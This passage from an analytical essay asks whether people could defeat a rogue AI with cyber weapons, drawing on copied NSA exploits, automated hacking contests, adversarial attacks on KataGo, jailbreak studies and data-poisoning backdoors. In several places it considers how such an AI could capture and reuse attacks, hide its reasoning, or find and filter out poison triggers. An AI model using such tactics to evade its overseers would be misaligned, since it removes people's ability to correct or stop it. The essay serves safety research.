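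Symantec thinks theft is possible but less likely than capture, and the tools Buckeye lacked support that view. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, the program from which American operators ran these tools. It also found a new flaw to make its exploit work on later versions of Windows. It would hardly have needed to do this if it had stolen the whole toolkit, because the Equation Group already had an exploit, EternalSynergy, that worked on those versions.

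Lechtik and Grossman (2019), in *UPSynergy*, found signs that Buckeye's tool was built from captured network traffic. Computers normally generate certain identifying numbers anew each time they open a file-sharing connection, but Buckeye's tool contained fixed values, as though someone had copied them from a recording. It also contained message fragments that it never used and what looks like the name of a computer. Lechtik and Grossman conclude that Buckeye recorded an American attack on a machine it was monitoring, probably a Chinese one, and rebuilt the exploit from the traffic, though they say they can't prove this beyond doubt.

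Most teams could not have rebuilt the exploit from a recording alone. Buckeye's engineers had to understand parts of the Windows file-sharing software that Microsoft has never documented, on several versions of Windows. Lechtik and Grossman infer that the engineers had been studying the same software as the NSA at about the same time, and with similar expertise. Buckeye's exploit was in some ways better than the original, EternalRomance. It wrote to the target's memory 3 times instead of 24, though it was more likely to crash the machine. Check Point's researchers believe this work cost a fraction of what the Americans had spent. Buckeye used the American backdoor almost unchanged but learned how the exploit worked and rewrote it.

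### Jian, a copy its users did not fully understand

The second Chinese case required less expertise, and the evidence for it is stronger. Itkin and Cohen were studying Jian, an exploit that Microsoft had attributed to the Chinese group APT31, when a search for one of its unusual features turned up files from the Shadow Brokers leak. Jian matched EpMe, a local Windows exploit from the Equation Group. The American version existed by 2013, while APT31's copy is dated October 2014 and the finished tool May 2015.

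Two teams do sometimes find the same flaw, and researchers at the RAND Corporation have put the chance of an outsider finding a given secret flaw at roughly 6 percent a year. So the shared flaw proves little here. The evidence against coincidence comes from details that have nothing to do with the flaw:

- Both programs give a hidden window the name "h", which the Equation Group had done in its exploits since 2008.
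- Both name a fictitious printer with the same two characters, a combination that makes no sense in Chinese, Korean or Japanese.
- Both arrange a set of fake objects in memory in the same order, although other orders would have worked.
- Jian has special instructions for Windows 2000, which never had this flaw. The Americans had a reason to include them, because EpMe shared code with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000.

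The last of these also shows who copied whom, and other mistakes suggest the same. The Chinese programmers began to renumber the Windows versions to suit their own habits but stopped halfway, so zero meant both "invalid" and a valid version. They also left in a message that wrongly calls the flaw an overflow. Itkin and Cohen take these as signs that APT31 was afraid of breaking code it did not fully understand. APT31 was still able to use the exploit, apparently for about two years.

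APT31 must have had the program files, since its copy drew on both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions. Itkin and Cohen suggest it could have obtained them during an American operation against a Chinese target, during one on a third party's network that APT31 was also watching, or by breaking into the Equation Group's own servers. The evidence doesn't show which happened, so APT31 may have stolen the files behind Jian from those servers rather than capturing them in use.

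Jian is also the weapon in this group known to have come closest to being used against its makers. The security team at Lockheed Martin, the American arms company, caught it and reported it to Microsoft, which patched the flaw in March 2017. That suggests an American target, though neither company has named the target.

### Weapons that insiders and brokers sold

Others may get a state's hacking tools by buying them from an insider instead of capturing them. Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of an American defence contractor that made such tools and was meant to sell them only to the American government and selected allies. He admitted that between about 2022 and 2025 he used his access to a secure network to steal at least eight exploit components and sell them to a Russian broker, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor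 Pleads Guilty* (October 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025) names his employer as Trenchant, a subsidiary of L3Harris.

In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. He sold the components for up to four million dollars in cryptocurrency, and his employer lost 35 million dollars, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The contracts also included further payments for continuing support, so the broker evidently expected to need help from someone who knew the tools. The Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) identifies the broker as Matrix LLC, also called Operation Zero, and describes the stolen components as zero-day exploits. Matrix resold them to at least one unauthorised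 user, according to a Treasury statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. It is less certain that anyone then attacked with them, since the prosecutor said only that they had "likely" been used against numerous victims.

Coruna, a set of 23 iPhone exploits, shows more clearly what resale can lead to. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it through three users in one year. In February 2025, Google's researchers saw a customer of a commercial surveillance company using part of it against chosen targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it in Ukrainian websites to attack selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on many fake financial websites to attack any visitor with a vulnerable iPhone.

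The criminals' version searched the phone for cryptocurrency wallets and for notes containing phrases such as "bank account", which Google's researchers would not expect from a surveillance company. The payload's log messages are in Chinese, while the comments in the exploits are in fluent English. Both facts suggest that someone had very probably replaced the original payload. On at least one site, the criminals carelessly installed a test version with its internal names still readable, and Google collected the whole kit. By then, Coruna did not work on iPhones with current software. In January 2024, Apple had patched the flaw that Google first saw Coruna use thirteen months later. An exploit that fails on updated devices may still be useful to attackers who don't need to break into particular ones.

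Google does not name Coruna's maker. The *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) from iVerify, a phone-security company, states that the United States built the kit. iVerify's Cole was slightly more cautious in an interview with WIRED, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026), where he called the tools "very likely" American. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant, Williams's employer, had developed Coruna at least in part. Nobody has shown that Coruna was among the things Williams sold, and Google says it is unclear how the kit passed from one user to the next. A second set of iPhone exploits, DarkSword, has spread in a similar way. Google's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that several surveillance companies and suspected state groups have used it since November 2025.

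### How often it happens, and to whom

Nobody knows what share of cyber weapons other groups acquire. In a 2019 press release, reprinted in Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, Symantec said Buckeye was the first group it had seen attack others with unknown exploits recovered from attacks on itself. Check Point's two studies discuss eight exploits from the leaked collection, at least two of which Chinese groups had copied or rebuilt before the leak. The researchers examined these exploits because the Chinese tools resembled them, so two in eight can't be taken as the overall rate.

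The public record is skewed in both directions. A weapon that was used and left no trace can't be counted, so the known cases make capture look more common than it is. But researchers could recognise Buckeye's tool and Jian as American only because the Shadow Brokers had published the originals, and even then nobody published the match between Jian and EpMe for almost four years. If a group has captured a weapon that never leaked, its copy would look like the group's own work, and there could be many such copies.

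Some weapons are also hard to study after capture. Gauss, a spying program that Kaspersky discovered in 2012, carried a payload encrypted with a key derived from the target computer's configuration. Kaspersky's researchers couldn't decrypt the payload and appealed to the public for help. The same kind of encryption would keep bystanders who found a stray copy from studying a weapon aimed at an AI, but it would hinder the AI less, because the AI's own computers would supply the key.

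The record firmly supports the part of the claim about AI that concerns capture. Human teams with ordinary resources rebuilt or copied some of the best exploits of an agency that was probably ahead of them, and one of those teams only half understood what it was copying. An AI would not need to be superhuman to do the same. If it were very good at reading code, it could shorten the work Buckeye's engineers had to do. Skill would help less with getting hold of the weapon. Buckeye was probably already recording traffic on the machine that the Americans attacked. An AI would need something similar, such as a log or another copy of itself that the attack did not reach.

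The record gives much weaker support to the other part of the claim, that the AI would use the weapon against its author. Apart from the possible American target of Jian, the known victims were mostly third parties, and in 2017 and 2025 many of them had not installed a patch. Third parties also stay exposed for as long as a weapon's makers keep the flaw it exploits secret. EpMe worked on millions of Windows computers from at least 2013 until March 2017, and for more than two of those years a Chinese group, APT31, had a working copy. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw, a patch would have blocked both APT31's copy and the NSA's own exploit.

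## Contests between attacking and defending programs, 1984–2025

Since the 1980s, programmers have held contests in which programs attack and defend without human help while a referee records the moves. The results are better evidence than the history of rebuilt and copied American exploits on whether the more capable side wins, and on whether a machine can capture an attack and reuse it before the contest ends. The engineers who rebuilt or copied those exploits worked by hand, and outsiders have had to infer what they did from traces in the code.

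### Core War

In 1984 the computer scientist A. K. Dewdney introduced readers of *Scientific American* to Core War, a game in which players write small programs, called warriors, for a simulated computer. The computer's memory is a ring of cells, typically 8,000, each holding one instruction. The simulator places the warriors at random in the ring and runs one instruction from each in turn. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponent's code. A warrior dies when it tries to run a cell that holds plain data, so the usual way to win is to write such data, called a "bomb", into a cell that the opponent will run.

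Three designs dominate the game. A bomber drops bombs at regular intervals without checking what is in the cells. If it hits every fourth cell, it needs 2,000 bombs to cover the ring and can't miss a warrior of four or more instructions. A replicator keeps copying itself, and it tends to beat a bomber because other copies are usually running by the time a bomb hits one. A scanner looks for occupied cells and attacks only those, which lets it clear copies faster than a replicator makes them. But scanning takes time, and a scanner often attacks scattered bombs as if they were enemy code, so it tends to lose to a bomber. Which warrior is better therefore depends on the opponent.

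Not every game of this kind has such a cycle. In Darwin, a forerunner that programmers at Bell Labs played in 1961, Robert Morris wrote a program that nobody could beat, and the game ended after a few weeks.

Researchers at MIT and the AI company Sakana AI have since used a language model to write warriors. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. When they simply asked it for a warrior, the result beat an average of 1.7 percent of 294 human-designed ones. They then had the model alter warriors repeatedly, ran each new version in the simulator and kept the best of each type. They did this for 1,000 steps against each human warrior separately. For each of 283 human warriors, the resulting collection included at least one evolved warrior that beat or tied with it, but a single evolved warrior did so against only about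 28 percent of the 294.

In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran the process in rounds, and each new warrior had to face all the earlier winners. Over the rounds, the warriors got better against human-designed warriors they had not trained against. One of the best beat 80 percent of these but still lost to about 15 percent. Training against more opponents also reduced cycles in which warrior A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These were 77 percent rarer than in runs where each new warrior faced only the previous winner.

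An attack on a particular AI would be closer to the first experiment, because the attacking program only has to beat that one target, even if it fails against almost everything else. Early tests with larger models brought no significant improvement, which suggests that repeated testing mattered more here than the model's ability. But the human-written warriors stayed the same through all 1,000 steps, and an AI that kept changing its own software would make this kind of rehearsal much less useful.

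### The Cyber Grand Challenge

On 4 August 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a contest in Las Vegas that was closer to real computer security. Seven automated systems, from more than a hundred entrants, had reached this final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. Over the day, each system defended its own copies of the same 82 network services and attacked its rivals' copies. Nobody was allowed to help the systems during the contest, which the teams expected to last about ten hours.

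*Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) describes the team's system, Mechanical Phish, which searched for flaws mainly by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. Fuzzing gets stuck at checks such as passwords, so a second component worked out mathematically which input would pass and gave it to the fuzzer. Other components tried to turn each crash into an exploit and to patch the service. DARPA had made this work easier by writing an operating system that offered programs only seven basic operations and no way to store files. Many team members thought the contest would have been impossible without it.

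The final had 95 rounds of at least five minutes. In each round, a team's score for a service was

$$\text{score} = A \times S \times E.$$

$A$ is availability, from 0 for a broken service to 100 for one that works at full speed. $S$ is security, 2 if no rival exploited the service in that round and 1 if any did. $E$ is evaluation, which starts at 1 and rises by one sixth for each rival the team exploits, reaching 2 if it exploits all six. Installing a patch took the service offline for a round, so $A$ was 0 for that round.

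Suppose a service is in play for ten rounds and the team has no exploit for it, so $E$ stays at 1. The team can leave the service unpatched, or submit a patch in round 2 that stops all attacks but slows the service enough to reduce its availability to 90.

| What happens | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| No patch, no attack | 10 × 200 | 2,000 |
| No patch, exploited in the last 3 rounds | 7 × 200 + 3 × 100 | 1,700 |
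| Patch submitted in round 2 | 2 × 200 + 0 + 7 × 180 | 1,660 |
| No patch, exploited in the last 7 rounds | 3 × 200 + 7 × 100 | 1,300 |

The patch raises a team's score only if rivals would otherwise exploit the service in at least four of the last seven rounds. Even with a patch that causes no slowdown, the team loses 200 points for the round offline, the same as it would lose from being exploited for two rounds. A team that is successfully attacking its rivals loses more, because $E$ multiplies the loss. DARPA had a reason to discourage patching, since a trivial change to a program is often enough to break an exploit written for the original.

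The final scores show how much this mattered:

| System | Points | Services it exploited | Services on which rivals exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (first) | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra (second) | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish (third) | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |

Mechanical Phish exploited more services than any other system and had fewer of its own exploited, yet it came third. It tried to patch every service and produced patches for 78 of the 82, but had to withdraw 17 because they broke the service or made it too slow. Team Shellphish estimates that the rounds offline alone lost it about 17,000 points, more than the gap between third place and first. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, patched only ten services. A fault took it offline for most of the second half, but by then it had exploited ten services, and its own services could keep earning points while it was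 inactive.

Team Shellphish later recalculated its score under other strategies. Mechanical Phish would have come second if it had never patched, and first if it had patched each service only after attacking it. A team that connected and did nothing would have scored 255,678, about 95 percent of Mayhem's total and enough for third place. These figures assume that rivals would have behaved the same way, which nobody can check, although the calculation does count a service as exploited from the first time anyone's exploit worked on it. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) uses the do-nothing entry to warn that reducing security to one number can reward bad security.

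Doing nothing scored well because exploits were scarce. Even the team that rivals exploited most widely lost points on only 18 of the 82 services. An exploited service also kept half its points, whereas an attacker who took over a real AI's computer could erase everything on it. The contest therefore doesn't show that an AI could safely leave its flaws unpatched, but it does show that patching has drawbacks and that a defender with excellent tools can lose by patching too often.

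The margins were also small enough that measurement error could have changed the rankings. Identical, unpatched services should have had identical availability, but the luckiest team's average was 1.6 percentage points higher than that of Mechanical Phish, the unluckiest. If the two had swapped luck, the difference between them would have changed by 3.2 percent, more than the gap between second and third place. At one point, a patch to one service appeared to slow all the other services Mechanical Phish had patched, so the system withdrew all its patches.

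After the final, Mayhem played against fourteen human teams in the annual hacking contest at the DEF CON conference and finished last. In 2016, the best automated system was still worse than strong human hackers. That result is a decade old, and the systems did not use language models.

### Patches that could harm whoever copied them

Competitors in the Cyber Grand Challenge could download each other's patched programs. DARPA allowed this to prevent patches that worked only because nobody could see them. But it also let a rival study a patch for gaps, or install the same patched program instead of writing its own.

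Mechanical Phish protected its patches against analysis and copying. It added code that recognised common analysis tools and made one of them hang, using a previously unknown flaw in the tool. Other code was meant to exhaust any program that tried to follow every possible path through it. It also added a fake flaw that looked easy to exploit, so that rivals would waste an attack on it. Each patched program also contained a real backdoor that opened only when given the answer to a mathematical puzzle. Shellphish had worked out the answers beforehand, and nobody else could do so within the ten seconds the rules allowed. A rival that copied the patch would have installed Shellphish's backdoor in its own service.

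These traps may never have caught anyone, because fear of them was enough to deter teams. Team Shellphish did not dare to run its own heavier analysis on rivals' patches and knows of no team that did. The code also accidentally broke part of the live display DARPA had prepared for the audience.

Attackers could make a virus dangerous to take apart by including code that attacks the tools used to study it. People who say that an AI would capture a virus usually assume that it could take the virus apart safely. Such traps would probably delay an AI more than stop it. Mechanical Phish had ten hours and 64 computers, and its builders could not repair it if something went wrong. An AI with more time could examine the virus on a separate machine that it was willing to lose. The traps would matter most if the AI had to respond within minutes, or if it copied captured code straight into its own systems.

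### Replacing the payload automatically

The criminals and spies who reused EternalBlue attached new payloads to it by hand. In 2017, *Your Exploit is Mine* (Bao, Wang and colleagues) showed that a program could do this for simpler exploits. Their system, ShellSwap, replays a captured exploit against a copy of the vulnerable program and records each step up to the point where the attacker gains control. It then looks for an input that reaches the same point but carries a different payload.

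Simply pasting in the new payload often fails. The vulnerable program may overwrite part of it before running it, or the new bytes may send the program down a path that never reaches the flaw. ShellSwap avoids the overwriting by rearranging the payload to fit the available memory. If the new bytes divert the program, it searches for another path to the flaw.

Bao and colleagues tested the method on 20 exploits for 11 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, each with five replacement payloads. It succeeded in 88 of 100 cases, while their rebuilt version of an earlier method succeeded in 31. All twelve failures involved four of the programs, so whether an exploit can be reused seems to depend heavily on the program it attacks. Longer payloads were also harder to fit. The two shortest worked in 95 percent of cases, and the two longest in 85 and 75 percent.

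Speed varied even more. Rearranging the payload was enough in 57 cases and took about 20 seconds on average, within a single five-minute round of the contest. The other 31 successes needed a new route, which took 2.6 hours on average, or about 31 rounds. A service could leave the contest after ten rounds, so many of those exploits would have been ready too late.

The payloads were only 22 to 37 bytes long, but a small payload can fetch a larger one over the network. A 19-byte payload that does this worked with 19 of the 20 exploits, though it needs the connection to stay open and no firewall to block the second part. A more serious limit is that ShellSwap needs an exploit that works again when replayed. A recording of the old attack is not enough if the target and the attacker agree on a fresh random number each time they connect.

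Attackers could try to design their weapon around such limits, but the AI they target wouldn't have to rely on ShellSwap's method. Buckeye's engineers didn't rely on it when they rewrote the American exploit. ShellSwap's 88 percent success rate does show that replacing a payload takes little understanding in many ordinary cases. The rate applies only once somebody has the exploit and a copy of the program it attacks, so it doesn't measure how often a defender would capture the exploit.

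### When to attack, patch or hold back

If every attack may hand the target a weapon, an attacker has to consider whether to use one at all. Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2017), in *How Shall We Play a Game?*, modelled this as a game between two players over many rounds. A player who knows of a flaw can attack with it, publish a patch, or keep it for later. Neither player knows whether the other has found the same flaw. The outcome depends on:

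- how likely each player is to discover the flaw in a given round;
- how likely each is to capture an attack and send it back, which the researchers call a ricochet;
- how quickly each installs a patch on all its machines;
- how long each needs to work out an exploit from the other's patch;
- how much each gains from a successful attack.

In earlier models, each player had only one move, and it was always best for at least one player to attack. In the new model, both players sometimes do best by publishing and patching. In other cases, a player does best by publishing the patch, waiting a few rounds and then attacking machines the other side has not yet fixed.

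A single exchange with invented numbers shows why waiting can pay. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 points to the attacker, but the same exploit sent back would cost 300, because the attacker has more machines to lose. The target has an even chance of capturing and reusing the exploit. An immediate attack is then worth

$$100 - 0.5 \times 300 = -50.$$

If the attacker publishes a patch and waits until its own side has patched 80 percent of its machines and the target only 30 percent, the attack is worth

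$$0.7 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 300 = 40.$$

If the target has also patched 80 percent, the value falls to −10. Unlike the full model, this simple version leaves out the risk that the target builds its own exploit from the patch.

The model's most useful result for the argument about AI is that a player who can send captured exploits back but can't patch quickly, or the reverse, may still be attacked. Deterrence requires both skills, so neither of the usual replies about a rogue AI is enough by itself. An AI that could turn a virus around but couldn't repair its own machines might still be worth attacking, especially if few of the humans' own systems had the same flaw.

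The model is less reliable as a guide to what the humans should do. It assumes that a player can't patch in secret, which is roughly true of a company like Microsoft with millions of customers but not of a laboratory that fixes its own computers. It also assumes that one player's loss is always the other's gain, but an exploit that spread to hospitals would hurt people without necessarily helping the AI. Bao and colleagues applied the model to the Cyber Grand Challenge and found that it would have greatly improved Mechanical Phish's result, though they were working with hindsight. David Brumley, a co-author of both papers, led the company that built Mayhem, and several other co-authors belonged to Shellphish.

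### The AI Cyber Challenge

In DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, the competing systems no longer attacked each other. The seven finalists built systems that used large language models to find and repair flaws. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the winning team's system, contrasts the simplified programs used in 2016 with the real open-source software used in the new contest, the kind that hospitals and energy companies depend on.

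The scoring changed too. Patches earned the most points because they saved developers the most work, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition. Demonstrating that a flaw existed earned fewer, and correctly judging a warning from another tool earned the fewest. Teams lost points for wrong patches. The security company Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, believes this penalty decided its place. Trail of Bits and the winner, Team Atlanta, spent the most on language models, about twice as much as the third-placed team.

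The organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. Between them, the systems found 54 and patched 43, or 77 and 61 percent, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA's published results give 86 and 68 percent. Dividing the same counts by 63 gives those rates, so DARPA may have left seven planted flaws out of that calculation. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37 percent and patched 25 percent, although the format was different.

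They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11 such flaws. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* reports that 12 of the 18 were in Java programs and six were in C programs. All 11 patches were for Java. Six flaws is a small sample, but the lack of patches for C matters because most operating systems, including those that AI models run on, are written largely in C or closely related languages.

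Kathleen Fisher of DARPA called the average time of 45 minutes to patch a flaw "game changing". The average cost was about 152 dollars per successful task, which could be finding a flaw, patching one, or assessing a warning. Dividing the total spending of 359,000 dollars by the 72 different flaws found gives roughly 5,000 dollars per flaw. Since seven teams searched the same code, much of that money paid for finding the same flaws again, and a single team would probably have spent less per flaw.

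These numbers are encouraging for defence but don't show that it has an advantage. The systems found 11 planted flaws that none managed to patch, and an attacker with the same tools could start from those. The contest did not require the systems to turn a demonstrated flaw into a reliable exploit, which takes further work. The figures also predate more capable models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

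### What the organisers kept out

Neither of DARPA's contests had live users. In 2016, a team whose patch broke a service only lost points, while a real owner may have customers or patients who depend on the service. In the Welchia and WannaCry outbreaks, patches already existed and the delay was in installing them, so writing a patch in 45 minutes would have made little difference. An AI that could patch its own servers without having to consider other users would avoid this delay, so the contests may understate its advantage over an ordinary company.

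In 2016 the organisers also gave each system the target programs, most of the network traffic and its rivals' patches. People attacking a rogue AI running on stolen machines would have to gather this information themselves without alerting the AI, which would make their task harder than Mayhem's.

The contests excluded physical control of the computers, which would usually favour the humans. Contestants in 2016 sent their exploits to the referee, who ran them only against the rival's services, so nobody could attack the computers running Mayhem or cut their power. Mayhem still spent most of the second half offline because of a fault in its own software, which the rules prevented its builders from repairing.

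## Weaker attackers against more capable AI systems, 2013–2026

DARPA's contests matched systems of roughly similar ability, so they don't show whether a much weaker attacker could beat a much stronger AI. The best evidence comes from the board game Go, where researchers trained a program that lost to a novice but beat the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

In 2013 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make a neural network mislabel a photograph by changing it so slightly that a person would see no difference. Image classifiers that rival people on ordinary pictures still fail on such adversarial inputs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) built on this research in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which tested whether a system far more capable than any human would have a similar weakness. They chose Go because Go programs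 play far better than people and train by playing against an opponent, which ought to expose their weaknesses.

### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it, known as its liberties. KataGo, an open-source program first published in 2019, picks promising moves with a neural network and then looks ahead to see where they lead. The number of "visits" measures how much it looks ahead before each move. At 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

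Wang and colleagues first trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo did not look ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the attacker took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program.

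Researchers repeated the training against the repaired KataGo and produced a much more effective attacker. The attacker started from random play and trained against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early versions and moving to stronger ones that looked further ahead. It could use KataGo's network to predict replies while planning its own moves. Its training took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

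This attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It won less often when KataGo looked further ahead, but still took 82 percent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 percent of 50 games at ten million. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on high-end home computers.

The attacker is nevertheless a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a researcher on the project and a Go novice, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to the project's web page *Human games*. The results form a cycle like those in Core War: KataGo beats the best professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and a novice beats the attacker.

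A human could also learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, studied records of the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, beat the strongest program available on a public Go server in 14 of 15 games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* calls him a strong amateur. In another game, he gave the program nine extra stones at the start and still won, though a top professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

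Both the attacker and Pelrine win by getting KataGo to build a large group that closes into a ring, then capturing it. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 percent. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

In a forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's developer David Wu gives what he calls an oversimplified explanation of why the network misjudges rings of stones. It seems to estimate a group's safety by following the connected stones in every direction and adding up liberties until it reaches the ends. A ring has no end, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly. Suppose a ring has 6 liberties and the enemy group it is racing to capture has 10. If the network goes round three times, it counts 18 and rates the ring as safe, although the ring is losing the race. Wu thinks the shortcut works on more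 than 99.9 percent of positions from natural games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

Wang and colleagues found some support for this. They compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which closed the ring in one of them. The activity differed sharply in a few parts of a single layer, and training KataGo on ring positions changed the same parts.

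The attacker was weak at Go, but training it took 2,223 GPU-days, equivalent to about six years on a single graphics processor. The attack disproves the general rule that the more capable side always wins, but finding it required all that computation. Pelrine then needed almost no resources to use it.

### Three defences and how far each failed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50 percent more training, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

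In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested KataGo after the developers had continued this training for longer, and tried two other defences. They alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's usual network passes information between neighbouring points, which David Wu thought might explain the mistake with rings.

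| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | A new kind of ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | Getting KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | A separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
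| The same | The same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | A retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed against attackers that trained against them, but they made the attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study, reports that the 65 percent in the first row fell to 27 percent when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The nine-round version lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had already faced. At 4,096 visits, it lost 4 percent of games to the separately trained attacker, compared with 97 percent for the original KataGo. However, the last attacker from the nine rounds did much better at high visits.

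The vision transformer's failure rules out one plausible cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, in which a program trains against an opponent that makes the same mistakes and so rarely exploits a misjudged ring.

Tseng and colleagues think their results suggest that attacking takes less computation than defending in Go. The separately trained attacker used less than 5 percent of the computation spent on the program it beat, and the last of the nine-round attackers used 26 percent. Within the nine rounds, however, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo against them, so defending against a known attack took relatively little. Tseng and colleagues could not find a defence that also covered attacks nobody had tried, including new versions of the ring that a human could easily answer.

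There is no public sign of a complete repair since then. KataGo's update log lists stronger networks up to April 2026 but no fix for rings. There also seems to be no published test of the attack on any network newer than May 2024, so the newest networks might do better.

### Whether larger models and longer reasoning help

Go programs are narrow, and a more general AI might reason its way out of such traps. Attacks on language models partly test this. Developers train the models to refuse certain requests, and attackers look for inputs that make them comply anyway. In 2025, researchers found that attackers could beat most published defences by adapting to them.

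The strongest results in favour of the reply come from OpenAI. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on two of the company's reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which had not been trained against those attacks. In many cases, the share of attacks that succeeded fell towards zero as the models spent more computation before answering, though there were important exceptions.

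Later studies narrowed this finding. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, but when an attacker had access to the intermediate reasoning steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. An AI running on its own machines could hide those steps from outsiders, although Wu and colleagues point to attacks that extract hidden reasoning or reach a model through its tools.

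*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) examined models that process images as well as text. Extra computation helped most when training had already made the model robust, and did little or nothing for models without that training. The Go results look similar. Giving the original KataGo 2,400 times as many visits cut the attacker's win rate only from 97 to 72 percent. Giving the version with nine rounds of defensive training eight times as many cut one attacker's win rate from 81 to 4 percent. The comparison is rough because the attackers were different.

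Making the model larger has also given mixed results. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared versions of the Qwen 2.5 language model with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. Increasing the size strongly protected the model against an attack that needs a lot of computation, but left it nearly as vulnerable to one that needs little. All three models are small by current standards, so the trend may not hold for the largest systems.

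Greater capability can make an AI more robust to attacks, especially if it has already trained against them. But the gain depends on the attack, and an attacker can choose one against which scale helps least. An AI that reasoned at length about every input would also work more slowly.

### Poisoned training data and damaged memory

Some attacks give the AI little to reason about. One kind plants a fault during training, and another damages the model's weights while it runs.

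In data poisoning, an attacker adds material to the texts from which a model learns. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned texts for large models as for small ones. People used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the texts, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

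Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. They wanted each model to produce gibberish when it saw the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

With 250 documents, this worked at every size. With 100, it did not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up a far smaller share of its data:

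$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680 \text{ tokens}}{260 \text{ billion tokens}} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

A token is a word or part of a word, and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. For the smallest model, the poisoned share was 0.0035 percent. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much less predictable the text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale already meant visibly damaged text, and the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

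The researchers found much the same when they taught a model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In that later training, they needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

A phrase that reduces a rogue AI to gibberish would be close to what people have in mind when they propose a virus. But somebody would have to plant it before the AI became a problem, which the AI's developer could do most easily. Anyone who learned the phrase could then disable the developer's ordinary products. The effect may also wear off. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German trigger, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether such triggers survive the full training that turns a raw model into a finished assistant.

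An AI with access to its training data could also search it for suspicious documents. Souly and colleagues point out that the poisoner has to act first, and the defender can then inspect the data and the finished model. I doubt that an AI would find every trigger this way, but if it could also filter its input, it would only need to block the trigger phrase.

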